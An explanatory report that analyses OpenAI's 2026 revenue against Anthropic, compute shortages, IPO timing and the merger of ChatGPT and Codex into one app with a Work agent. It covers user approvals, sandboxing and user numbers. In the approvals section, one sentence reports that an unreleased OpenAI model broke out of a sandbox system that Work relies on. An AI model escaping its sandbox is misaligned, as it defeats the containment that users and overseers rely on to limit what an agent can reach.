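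The first row and Neowin's report that Anthropic had already moved ahead by April can both be correct, because a run rate reflects only the most recent sales. Anthropic was growing so quickly that its sales at the end of the quarter were far above its average for the three months. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in actual quarterly revenue between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

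The reorganization came halfway through that quarter, but it would be unfair to blame it for OpenAI losing its lead. Anthropic's revenue had already been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold, though OpenAI was still one of the fastest-growing companies of its size in history. The research group Epoch AI projected from this earlier growth that Anthropic's revenue might pass OpenAI's in the middle of 2026.

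OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter from the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. It had grown by only 18% in the second quarter, Zhitong Finance reported. Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. The Straits Times says OpenAI had "regained momentum", which is true compared with its own second quarter. But OpenAI's revenue only went from 58% of Anthropic's to 59%, and Anthropic's lead grew from about $5 billion a quarter to $7 billion.

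### Are the two revenue figures comparable?

Anthropic and OpenAI count some of their sales differently. Both sell their models partly through cloud companies such as Microsoft, which keep a share of the price. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer paying a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as an expense. For certain sales of this kind, OpenAI records only the part it keeps.

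An accounting professor told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about this, depending on their contracts and on who is responsible for serving the customer. Neither method is necessarily wrong, but Anthropic's produces a larger number.

The effect is too small to change who was ahead. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that using OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 6% to 10%. Its third-quarter revenue would then be between $15.3 billion and $16 billion, still more than 1.5 times OpenAI's. The estimate relies on one unnamed person, but it would have to be far too low for OpenAI to be ahead.

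Comparing one company's run rate with another's quarterly results is also unfair, because a fast-growing company's run rate is usually more than four times its latest quarterly revenue. OpenAI reported $10 billion for the third quarter, or $40 billion annualized, but its run rate at about the same time was $50 billion. OpenAI calculates its run rate by combining revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

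Anthropic's revenue is also better documented. Anthropic published its results in a filing with American financial regulators before selling shares to the public, while OpenAI's figures come from what it told investors and what reporters learned.

### More money from businesses

Enterprise sales growth was the most encouraging news for OpenAI's strategy. Friar said in November that the enterprise business had doubled in a single quarter and now brought in half of the company's revenue, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. Consumer sales grew 20%, and OpenAI had more than 100 million subscribers.

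Half of $10 billion is $5 billion, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $2.5 billion from enterprise customers and about $4.2 billion from consumers. Together these make $6.7 billion, the total OpenAI had reported. Business customers therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the third quarter's growth. In March, OpenAI had expected enterprise revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year, and it reached this goal early. Friar told investors in August that business customers were already bringing in more revenue than consumers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*).

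Still, OpenAI's $5 billion from businesses was much less than Anthropic's $17 billion, most of which probably came from business customers too. But the investors who spoke to Forlini thought OpenAI's well-known consumer brand, which had looked like a distraction for much of the year, might prove a strength and bring higher profit margins.

OpenAI's revenue then seems to have stopped growing. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. They said customers were not spending more, and mainly blamed the disappointing debut of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also connects the stagnation to the model's debut. OpenAI responded that its advertising business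 was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. Two flat months don't prove that OpenAI has stopped growing, but they make it hard to argue that it was about to overtake Anthropic.

### Did the reorganization make a difference?

Most accounts of OpenAI's better summer credit its models and prices. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35% since the start of July, "with the launch of GPT 5.6 in July jolting the company’s performance". Willison (2026) quotes this in a post about the newspaper's article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. According to Forlini, The Information reported in October that programmers were increasingly using OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts made them among the cheapest available. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third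 Quarter* cites demand for newer models and enterprise products.

Anthropic faced some of the pressure on prices. According to its filing, price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That explains only a little of its slowdown. With another $600 million, its revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

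OpenAI had also started to win back programmers before the reorganization could have helped. In *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund describes developers returning to OpenAI for GPT-5.5 because heavy demand for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had hurt its performance and led Anthropic to tighten usage limits. OpenAI had new computing capacity on the way and could now offer its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Friar said OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had held it back from such deals, but she expected the main benefit to come in 2027.

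The reorganization plausibly helped too. A new model earns more if people can use it in a good product, and combining the teams may have made it easier to finish ChatGPT Work in time for July's new model. Friar named coding products among the reasons enterprise sales grew. But Codex was growing quickly before May, and the plan to combine it with ChatGPT also predated the reorganization. OpenAI might have achieved much of the same growth with its old teams.

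In the autumn, OpenAI's revenue went from growing by nearly half in one quarter to not growing for two months. OpenAI had kept the combined product organization, but its newest model disappointed customers, who had liked the previous one. This suggests that OpenAI's sales depended more on the quality of its latest model than on how Brockman arranged the product teams, though the comparison is rough because prices and competing products were also changing.

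## What part did scarce compute and the planned share listing play?

A shortage of compute is the best-documented reason for OpenAI's cuts, especially the closure of Sora, because Brockman and the company both cited it publicly. The shortage explains the May reorganization less well, since OpenAI wanted to give agents to far more people, and agents need a lot of compute. The planned share listing probably added some pressure, but mainly reporters have drawn that connection.

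### What Brockman said about the shortage

The Next Web wrote in May that Brockman had said on "a recent podcast", which it did not name, that OpenAI's computing power was "not enough for even a personal assistant and the Codex line". The closest match is his spring interview with Big Technology, but the wording there is different. In that interview, Brockman said OpenAI's top two priorities were a personal assistant that knows its user and an AI that can solve hard problems. He said OpenAI was "not even going to have enough compute to fund those two things", let alone everything else it could build.

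The Next Web's version may be a loose paraphrase of this, or it may come from another interview. The main difference is that "hard problems" covers more than Codex. Brockman's example was a physicist who gave OpenAI's model a problem he had been working on for some time and had a solution 12 hours later.

Asked why OpenAI would turn toward business when it seemed to be winning with consumers, Brockman denied that it was making that turn and said it couldn't focus on everything. He mentioned creative expression and entertainment, the category Sora belonged to, among the uses, but did not place them in his top two.

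He also had a technical reason for dropping Sora. He described it as a different branch of the "tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT and Codex, built in a very different way. OpenAI can use an improved GPT model for conversation, programming and speech, whereas improvements to Sora mostly helped Sora alone. Maintaining both branches required two sets of experiments and training runs.

This explains why OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator, which is also popular for entertainment. Brockman said it was built on the GPT architecture, so OpenAI could keep investing in it without supporting a second kind of model. He answered "absolutely, yes" when asked whether OpenAI might miss something by focusing so heavily on one kind.

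Brockman had some incentive to emphasize the shortage, because he was responsible for persuading partners to build data centers. At a conference in June, he said, "There just is not going to be enough compute in the world," according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. He estimated that 10 or 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT.

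Those numbers make it harder to explain the May reorganization by scarce compute. Brockman wanted to bring agents to everyone who used ChatGPT, which could mean 50 to 100 times as many people using them. Combining the teams might save engineers some work, but the product they were building would make the shortage worse. The shortage also continued past the summer. In November, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered Dots, its new personal agents, "compute heavy".

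### How OpenAI divides its chips

OpenAI does not publish how it divides compute between research and products. In 2024, Fortune reported that the company reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter. A research team could therefore plan a few months ahead, but it had no guarantee of keeping its share.

The budget could also change between reviews. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator, and demand grew so high that the company ran out of chips to run it. Brockman said the company made "very painful decisions" to take a large amount of compute from research, and Gizmodo quotes him calling this "sacrificing the future for the present".

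Research loses this kind of contest because users notice within minutes when OpenAI has too few chips for ChatGPT, and some of them will try a competitor. Nobody outside the company notices a delayed experiment. Research can usually wait a week, but repeated delays do damage that may only appear months later in a weaker model.

OpenAI's products also share a limited supply of chips. Cutting Sora helped most directly by freeing the chips that had made videos, which could then run Codex or be used for research.

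### What does an hour on a chip cost?

A simple example shows why a free product can be expensive even when it uses little electricity. *The prices here are made up for illustration and are not OpenAI's.*

Suppose OpenAI has already paid for a chip, and that running it for an hour uses 12 cents' worth of electricity. It could use that hour in one of two ways:

- **Free videos.** OpenAI earns nothing and pays for the electricity, so it loses 12 cents.
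- **Coding work for a paying customer.** The customer pays $6. After electricity, OpenAI has $5.88.

If a paying customer is waiting for the chip, using it for the videos leaves OpenAI $6 worse off, 50 times the cost of the electricity. Economists call this an opportunity cost. If nobody is waiting, the chip would otherwise sit idle, and the videos cost only the 12 cents of electricity.

Whether Sora was worth running therefore depended on what else could use its chips. In Sora's first weeks, OpenAI could hope that free videos would attract people who would pay later. By March 2026, Codex was growing quickly and Sora's audience was shrinking. Sora's reported losses would not include the money OpenAI could have earned by using those chips for other products.

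Real decisions are more complicated than this example. Many people use Codex through a monthly subscription, so an extra hour of work for them brings in no extra money that day, though it may let OpenAI relax a usage limit and keep a customer who would have left. Free products can also earn money through advertising, as ChatGPT does. Research isn't sold, but a better model could be worth more than either use in the example.

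Altman has described the whole company in similar terms. "We rent or buy compute, and then we resell it at a margin," he said on the podcast Core Memory in April, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*. He added that this could keep growing because demand was "just unlimited".

"Unlimited" was too strong a word for demand at a profitable price, though demand for a free product may be close to it. OpenAI cut its prices during 2026, and its revenue was flat in October and November. A company short of chips, with customers waiting, would normally raise its prices. OpenAI may have been willing to earn less per chip to win programmers back from Anthropic, or its supply may have improved by then.

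### How much did OpenAI plan to spend?

In early 2026 OpenAI reportedly told investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030, less than half its earlier commitments of roughly $1.4 trillion. The two figures may not cover the same years or contracts, so the real reduction could be smaller than the difference between them.

The lower figure averages $120 billion a year over the five years from 2026 to 2030, more than twice the $50 billion revenue run rate OpenAI had reached by the end of November 2026. The company would need much higher revenue, a great deal of outside funding, or both.

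OpenAI was also spending faster than planned. *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026. In February it had planned on $25 billion. The cuts make more sense as an attempt to put scarce chips to better use than as mainly an attempt to save money, which would have failed. A chip costs OpenAI about the same whether it is making videos or writing code.

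The lower spending target also means that OpenAI was short of compute partly because it could not afford all the chips it wanted, not only because too few had been made.

### One person in charge of chips and products

Before April 2026, an argument over chips could involve Simo, Altman and Brockman. To launch something that needed more computing capacity than she had, Simo had to persuade people who did not report to her.

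After May, Brockman could settle much of this himself. Suppose the team building an agent for ChatGPT wants to release it to all subscribers in July, but a new data center is running a month late. The head of products might learn about the delay too late to change the launch, and the head of infrastructure might not know which subscribers mattered most. Brockman would know both, so he could release the agent to a smaller group, take chips from another product, or ask the engineers to make the agent run on less compute.

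By Altman's account, Brockman was well suited to deciding what to focus on. Altman said on Core Memory that focusing was not his own instinct, and that when he wanted to do more things, Brockman would ask, "Is this the most important thing?" The AI Corner newsletter interprets this question as having led to the end of Sora and a planned social network, but Altman's quoted remarks don't name any project.

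Research remained outside the product organization, so the arrangement did not end the competition for compute between current users and future models, which Brockman had called painful. Resolving it still required Altman, but the two could at least discuss it quickly. Brockman told Fortune's editor-in-chief in December that they still spoke about six times a day, for a couple of minutes each time.

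When one person runs both products and infrastructure, nobody else has the job of arguing the other side. A separate head of products would have a reason to defend a small product that might grow, and a separate head of infrastructure would have a reason to doubt an optimistic sales forecast. One person may still consider both arguments, but his colleagues will hear only his conclusion and may find it harder to spot a mistake.

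The risk is greatest when OpenAI decides how many chips to buy, because Brockman both predicts demand for the products and wants the data centers. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, praised his "maniacal focus" on making sure the world has enough compute, and told Fortune (2025) that his insistence on thinking big had been essential to their deal. That quality is more useful for negotiating for chips than for checking whether the company needs them. Friar, the chief financial officer, could still object to the cost.

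Having a separate advocate doesn't guarantee a team compute either. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far to Superalignment, the safety team that Leike led with Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received that share, despite Sutskever's support.

### When did OpenAI plan to sell shares?

The Next Web reported in May that OpenAI was preparing to go public in the last quarter of 2026 at a valuation of about $852 billion. On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for an IPO with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. It explained that it was sharing the news itself because it thought somebody would leak it (Fortune, 2026). It was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to Ghaffary and Lipschultz's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files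 for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (2026).

A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's finances before the public sees them. It does not oblige the company to sell any shares. By early December OpenAI had not published its filing, and the expected date had moved:

| When in 2026 | Where the date came from | Expected listing |
|---|---|---|
| May | Press report | October to December 2026 |
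| Late June | Press report | Possibly 2027 |
| August | Friar, speaking to staff | 2027, or sooner if growth held up |
| September | Altman, in an interview | Not in 2026 |
| Early November | Brockman, at a conference | Ready in 2027 |
| 1 December | Press report | First half of 2027 |
| 8 December | Brockman, at a conference | 2027 "most likely" |

The $852 billion in the May report was the value investors had put on OpenAI in its March funding round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). It may not have been a real target, since a company usually hopes to list for more than its last private valuation. By the end of June, Altman was reportedly holding out for $1 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026).

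In September, Altman gave a different reason for the delay. He said OpenAI would not list that year because of its work on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). He called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. Both reasons could be true, but Altman publicly gave only the safety reason, which was also the more flattering one. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that Friar had told staff in August that the date depended partly on growth.

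OpenAI also lowered its private fundraising targets because investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it was trying to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, still nearly 50% above its March valuation, and had not yet completed the round.

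### Would fewer products make the company easier to sell?

The Next Web made the strongest connection between the listing and the reorganization, which it called "IPO-facing". It argued that one platform would be easier to present to large investors than separate apps. The article does not attribute this argument to OpenAI or to anyone involved in the listing, so it appears to be the reporter's own reasoning.

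The reasoning is sensible because a listed company has to explain its results every three months, and investors want to know which products are growing and which are losing money. Reporters had better evidence linking the planned listing to Sora's closure than to the reorganization, since the Wall Street Journal connected the app's closure to OpenAI's IPO preparations.

But investors may pay more for a company that could succeed in several markets than for a narrow one. Before the cuts, Brockman had compared OpenAI to Disney, which uses the same characters in films, theme parks and streaming, and that story could also attract investors.

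The Financial Times also reported in June that OpenAI was preparing its super app overhaul "ahead of" the planned IPO, according to *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026). That phrase describes timing, and the reasons given for the overhaul were competition with companies such as Anthropic and a belief that the future of AI belonged to agents.

OpenAI's public explanations for narrowing its work in the spring were about compute and the progress of its models. The published parts of Brockman's May memo do not mention an IPO. He made a clearer connection to the listing on 3 December, when he told employees in a memo to "lean into the pressures that correlate with running a disciplined business" (CNBC, quoted by Lichtenberg). He also said OpenAI would judge itself mainly by time-discounted revenue, which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner,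 and no longer by weekly users. This shows that Brockman was managing the company with public investors in mind by the end of the year, but it is weak evidence of what he was thinking in May.

His presentation to investors was also fairly broad. On 8 December he called OpenAI "a very simple business", then discussed ChatGPT's very large audience, health questions, subscriptions, advertising and business customers. He put advertising at a yearly rate of $2 billion to $3 billion. A few days earlier, Friar had explained that the $3 billion figure was the $8.2 million spent on Cyber Monday, a peak shopping day, multiplied by 365. She warned against overselling it.

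### Which explanation is stronger?

The evidence that scarce compute played a part is much stronger than the evidence that the planned listing did. Brockman explained the shortage at length before the reorganization, OpenAI gave it as a reason for closing Sora, and the Journal's reporting from inside the company supported this. The case for the listing rests mostly on timing and on what usually appeals to investors. OpenAI went ahead with the merged app in July, after reports that the IPO might slip to 2027, so the project evidently did not depend on listing in 2026.

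Neither scarce compute nor the planned share listing explains much about why OpenAI ended the adult mode or Instant Checkout. A chip shortage also doesn't determine which products should get the available chips. OpenAI chose coding and office work partly because Anthropic had shown how much businesses would pay for them.

The two explanations overlap most in how OpenAI pays for its chips. A share sale could raise a lot of money for data centers, but investors will first want evidence that the company earns more from its compute than it spends on it. Moving chips from free videos to paying customers helps provide that evidence. It also improves service for those customers, which OpenAI would have wanted even without plans to sell shares.

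## How were ChatGPT and Codex merged, and did people use the result?

OpenAI put ChatGPT and Codex into one desktop app on 9 July 2026, eight weeks after the reorganization. The same day it released ChatGPT Work, an agent for people who don't program, built on the same system as Codex. By mid-October more than 40 million people a week were using Work or Codex. That number had grown quickly but was still a small share of ChatGPT's audience, and because it combines the two products, it is a poor measure of Codex's own growth.

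### What OpenAI had to combine

OpenAI had to combine the prices of ChatGPT and Codex, the tools each could use and the software that runs the agent. This was harder than putting the two products behind one icon.

According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, the existing Codex app became the new ChatGPT app through a regular update. People with the old ChatGPT app had to download the new one. They could also keep the old app, renamed ChatGPT Classic, which continued to get new models and security fixes but might not get new agent features.

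The new app has three modes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, a help page that the company was still updating in the autumn, divides them roughly like this:

| Mode | Meant for | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Quick questions, searches and conversation | OpenAI's servers |
| Work | Research, documents, spreadsheets and presentations | OpenAI's servers or, in the desktop app, the user's computer |
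| Codex | Writing, testing and reviewing software | The user's computer or OpenAI's servers |

One subscription covers ordinary chats, Work and Codex. Work and Codex share a usage allowance, so fixing software with Codex can leave less for writing a report with Work. Complicated tasks use more of the allowance than simple ones. OpenAI counts ordinary chats separately.

Work and Codex also share plugins, which connect the agent to programs such as Slack, Outlook or Google Drive. Before the merger, a company might have had to set up the same connection in both products.

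The deepest change was to the harness, the software around the model, which Work shares with Codex. The two modes still look different. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Codex from 0 to 10M Users* (2026), Akshay Nathan, who leads core product engineering at OpenAI, gave the example of asking both for a retirement calculator in a spreadsheet. Codex may show each change to the underlying files, as a programmer would expect, while Work hides those details. The modes also have different default safety settings for what the agent can access.

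Chat kept its older harness. Nathan said OpenAI had spent years making it quick and giving it a personality people liked, while the company had learned from Codex how much an agent could do with a whole computer. So in July OpenAI combined two agents and offered the chatbot alongside them.

### From the phone to the desktop

OpenAI had started bringing Codex into ChatGPT before Brockman reorganized the teams. On 22 April it released workspace agents for business and education customers. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as powered by Codex. A team could build an agent for a recurring task, such as preparing a report, and share it among colleagues.

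Codex reached ChatGPT's phone app on 14 May, the day before the reorganization. According to OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), the phone connected to a computer where Codex was already running, and the files and passwords stayed on that computer. From the phone, a programmer could look at test results, choose between two approaches to a problem or approve a command. OpenAI offered the feature as a preview on every plan, including Free.

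At a livestreamed event on 2 June called "Intelligence at Work", OpenAI confirmed that Codex was coming to the ChatGPT app, as Digital Applied (2026) reported. It was due in the next few weeks, according to Morelli's *OpenAI is putting Codex in every ChatGPT app*. OpenAI also introduced six plugins for jobs such as sales, data analysis and investment banking. Together they contained 62 apps and 110 "skills", according to OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026). Another new feature, Sites, let business customers turn their work into a small website, such as a dashboard, and share it with colleagues.

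That week the Financial Times reported that OpenAI would also redesign ChatGPT's website and phone app. According to Goria, the plan included apps from partners such as Canva and Booking.com.

The July launch may have had to wait for US government approval, because Work runs on GPT-5.6, which came out the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* reports that the Trump administration had restricted the model to selected organizations about two weeks earlier, and that OpenAI had only just received approval to release it to everyone.

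OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced the new desktop app for Mac and Windows, with a built-in browser to replace Atlas. The app offered all three modes on every plan, including Free. But OpenAI limited Work to paid plans on the web and on phones, and still did so in the autumn. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and those with only a phone did not yet have the agent that Brockman planned to give everyone.

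Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* said in its subheading that the super app had arrived, while The Decoder called the release a likely step toward one. The Decoder's description seems more accurate. The desktop app had the chatbot, coding agent and browser that OpenAI had promised, but people still had to choose a mode, and they couldn't select Codex on the web or a phone.

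### What OpenAI changed afterwards

At launch, a Work conversation started on a phone did not appear in the desktop app. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation and remarked that the company was trying "unsuccessfully" to clarify its product. On 16 July, a week after the launch, OpenAI rearranged the desktop app to make it easier to choose between Chat and Work and to continue a job on another device, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026).

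The larger additions came in September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list several:

- From 23 September, people could give Work a task by speaking to it.
- From 29 September, Enterprise customers could start Codex tasks on the web or a phone and run them on OpenAI's servers, even with their own computer asleep.
- On the same day, Enterprise customers got recurring tasks that a whole team could manage, and a version of ChatGPT that answered questions in Slack and Microsoft Teams.

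This was an extra option for people who already used Codex on their own computers, unlike the original cloud version. Enterprise teams could share a cloud setup.

### One task before and after the merger

Suppose a furniture store manager wants to turn a spreadsheet of last month's sales into a two-page report and email it to the owner.

In early 2026 she would typically have uploaded the spreadsheet to ChatGPT and asked for a summary. She would then have pasted the text into a document, fixed the layout, added a chart and emailed it. ChatGPT could do much of the thinking and writing, but she had to move everything between programs. Codex could already work with files directly, but a store manager had little reason to install a programming tool.

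With Work in the desktop app, the same job goes roughly like this:

1. She selects Work and opens the folder that contains the spreadsheet.
2. She connects her email account with a plugin, if she hasn't already.
3. She describes the report, points to last month's as a model and says who should receive it.
4. The agent reads the spreadsheet, does the calculations and creates the document. She can watch, answer questions or change her instructions.
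5. She checks the report and asks for corrections.
6. She approves the email, and the agent sends it.

She can then schedule the job to run every month. On a phone, Work can't read files stored on her computer, so she would have to upload the spreadsheet or keep it in a connected service such as Google Drive.

### What does the user have to approve?

The store manager chooses which folder the agent can open and separately authorizes the connection to her email. OpenAI advises people to share only the files a task needs. Even if the agent works on her own computer, OpenAI may store her messages and details of the task on its servers.

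OpenAI is less precise about approvals during the task. It tells users they can "approve important actions" and decide when the agent needs their permission, but its general guide to Work does not list which actions count as important. Sending an email probably should require approval, because it shares information with someone else and is hard to undo. Creating a draft probably shouldn't, because approving every draft would take up much of her afternoon.

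Users who give Work a task by voice on the web or a phone still have to approve its actions on the screen rather than by voice. At large companies, administrators can restrict what the agent does in connected programs. OpenAI also has a second check called Auto-review, in which another model examines important actions before they happen.

OpenAI's strictest controls are on payments. In November it introduced Wallet, which lets its Dots agents pay for things. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a partly translated set of release notes, explains that before each purchase, the user sees the seller, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent and the seller never see the real card number.

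Approval can stop the agent from emailing the wrong person, but a mistake in the sales figures will still get through unless the manager checks them. OpenAI's approval rules also apply to tasks that start automatically, so a report due at six in the morning could wait until she wakes up. These controls depend on the agent staying inside its sandbox, the environment that limits what it can reach. Latent Space noted that an unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken out of a sandbox system that Work also relies on.

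### What happened to the API?

OpenAI kept the API as a separate product with its own prices. Developers got GPT-5.6 on the same day as ChatGPT and Codex users, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent with GPT-5.6 models* adds that they could choose among three versions, named Sol, Terra and Luna. They also got programmatic tool calling, which lets a model use tools through code, and a test feature for running several agents together. Developers could therefore build some of the same abilities into their own products.

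In September, OpenAI let large customers manage employees' access to the API and ChatGPT in the same place. In November, it let developers keep processing for GPT-6 Luna, one of its newer models, inside India, Japan or Australia, which may help companies with strict rules about where their data goes. Programmers could also use Codex with an API key and pay by the token, without relying on the allowance in a ChatGPT plan.

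Developers still have reason to worry about the merger. In June OpenAI introduced a sales plugin that finds promising customers, prepares for meetings and updates records. A small company that uses OpenAI's API to sell an assistant for salespeople would pay OpenAI for every token its product uses, while its customers may already have the plugin as part of a ChatGPT subscription. The company could turn its assistant into a plugin too, but it would then be listed in OpenAI's directory and have to follow OpenAI's rules.

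OpenAI has tightened control most clearly over what people build inside ChatGPT. For several years customers could make custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files. In September OpenAI said it planned to retire them in favor of plugins. On 26 October it stopped most of the affected Enterprise customers from creating new ones, and it set the standard retirement date as 11 December. Customers with an approved extension have until February 2027. OpenAI provides a way to move a custom GPT to a plugin, but a company with dozens has to test each replacement and check who can use it.

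This didn't affect software built on the API, and the API changes OpenAI announced around the merger added features without imposing new restrictions. That's reassuring but not conclusive, because release notes wouldn't show whether a startup had lost its customers to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI has also offered developers some help with sales. In September it began testing a marketplace where large customers can spend part of the money they have committed to OpenAI on other companies' software. The customers sign contracts directly with those companies, so OpenAI is only partly an intermediary.

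### How many people used it?

OpenAI has published user numbers often, but it changed what it was counting when it launched Work.

| Date in 2026 | Products counted | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| February | Codex | Under 1 million |
| 14 May | Codex | Over 4 million |
| 2 June | Codex | Over 5 million |
| 12 July | Codex and Work | 6 million |
| 21 July | Codex and Work | Over 10 million |
| 29 September | Codex and Work | Over 35 million |
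| Mid-October | Codex and Work | Over 40 million |

The May and June figures come from OpenAI's own posts. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* takes the February and 12 July figures from Sottiaux. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) gives the later July total, which it says counts weekly users rather than paid accounts. 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports the September figure from OpenAI's developer conference. The October figure comes from 机器之心's retelling of Shipper's history of Codex.

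About a fifth of Codex's users in June, or roughly a million people, were not programmers. OpenAI said their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. The non-programmers mostly used Codex to make things like reports and spreadsheets, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

The June figure in the table counts only people who used Codex, while the October figure also counts people who used Work, so the eightfold increase does not show that Codex itself grew that much. For example, an accountant who has used ChatGPT for years might ask it for a budget spreadsheet. Nathan said that Chat tries to steer people to Work for this kind of request. If she follows the suggestion, she counts toward the October total even if she has never opened Codex.

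Latent Space put "Codex from 0 to 10M Users" in the title of its interview, but the 10 million was a combined figure that included people who used only Work. Latent Space reasoned that everyone who uses Work is also using the Codex harness. The software does work that way, but most people who use only Work probably don't think of themselves as Codex users.

Codex gained about a million weekly users in the 19 days between OpenAI's May and June announcements. If it had kept growing at that pace, it would have had about 12 million by mid-October, and the other 28 million would have been people who used only Work. This is a rough estimate, and the real split could be quite different, because OpenAI's recent totals don't separate the two products.

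It is also unclear how much somebody has to do to count as a user. In July, 凤凰网科技's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained that OpenAI had not said whether "active" meant daily or weekly, or what activity it required. OpenAI's later figures were weekly, but they leave the required activity undefined, so one short request may count the same as a week of constant use.

OpenAI also encouraged the July rush. It reset everyone's usage allowance when the combined user total reached 6 million and again at 8 million, and it temporarily removed the five-hour usage limit for most subscribers. Within 48 hours of the launch, traffic was about twice its previous peak, 董 reports. OpenAI got about 10% more capacity per subscriber out of its systems. It also cut the amount of text the model could consider at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, because the larger limit had caused unexpected charges.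 Anthropic evidently took the growth seriously, since it raised Claude Code's weekly limits by half within hours of OpenAI's announcement that it had passed 7 million users.

The promotion can't easily explain the whole increase, since the total roughly quadrupled between late July and mid-October. Either people kept coming back, or enough new people arrived to replace those who left.

The combined figure for Codex and Work is more useful for judging Brockman's plan, because his goal didn't depend on which of the two names people used for their agent. In March, ChatGPT had about 450 weekly users for every person who used Codex. By late September, when OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, there were about 34 for every person who used either agent, which means around 3% used one in a given week.

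There is less evidence about how people used the agents, and most of it predates the merger. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* looked at a sample of individual Codex users. By May, 80.6% had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than half an hour, and 25.6% had made one estimated at more than eight hours. These estimates measure the size of the tasks and don't show whether Codex did them well.

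OpenAI's employees used Codex far more heavily. Measured in tokens, it produced over 85% of the average employee's AI-generated text and 99.8% of the company's total. The company-wide share is higher because the heaviest users of AI relied on Codex almost entirely. Nathan said that employees in finance and marketing were proud of using it and felt they had gained a superpower, which helped persuade OpenAI to build Work. But enthusiasm inside OpenAI had been a poor guide to how the first version of Codex would do, so the growth outside the company is better evidence that Work was useful.

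### Do casual users and programmers need different products?

A reasonable argument against the merger was that a single app could end up too simple for programmers and too complicated for other users. A programmer wants to see which lines of code changed and to run commands, while someone who needs help with a message to a grieving friend wants a kind, quick answer. As recently as February, Sottiaux had told Every that his team was "pushing the frontier on professional software development", which seems a narrower aim than building an app for everybody.

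Other users complained at launch that the modes were too similar. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one person said nothing seemed to change when they switched between Work and Codex, and another couldn't see why anyone would bother to switch. A third joked that the app's descriptions, "For getting work done" for Work and "For developers" for Codex, were a bit aggressive toward developers.

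OpenAI made the two modes similar on purpose. Nathan said it had considered separate apps, or completely separate experiences within one app, but decided against them because AI was blurring the boundaries between jobs. An engineer might now plan an event and a marketer might build a website, so OpenAI wanted both to be able to do everything in either mode. "We don't want the user to need to choose which experience they're in," he said. In July, however, users had to choose between two modes that could do nearly the same things, so the confusion was understandable.

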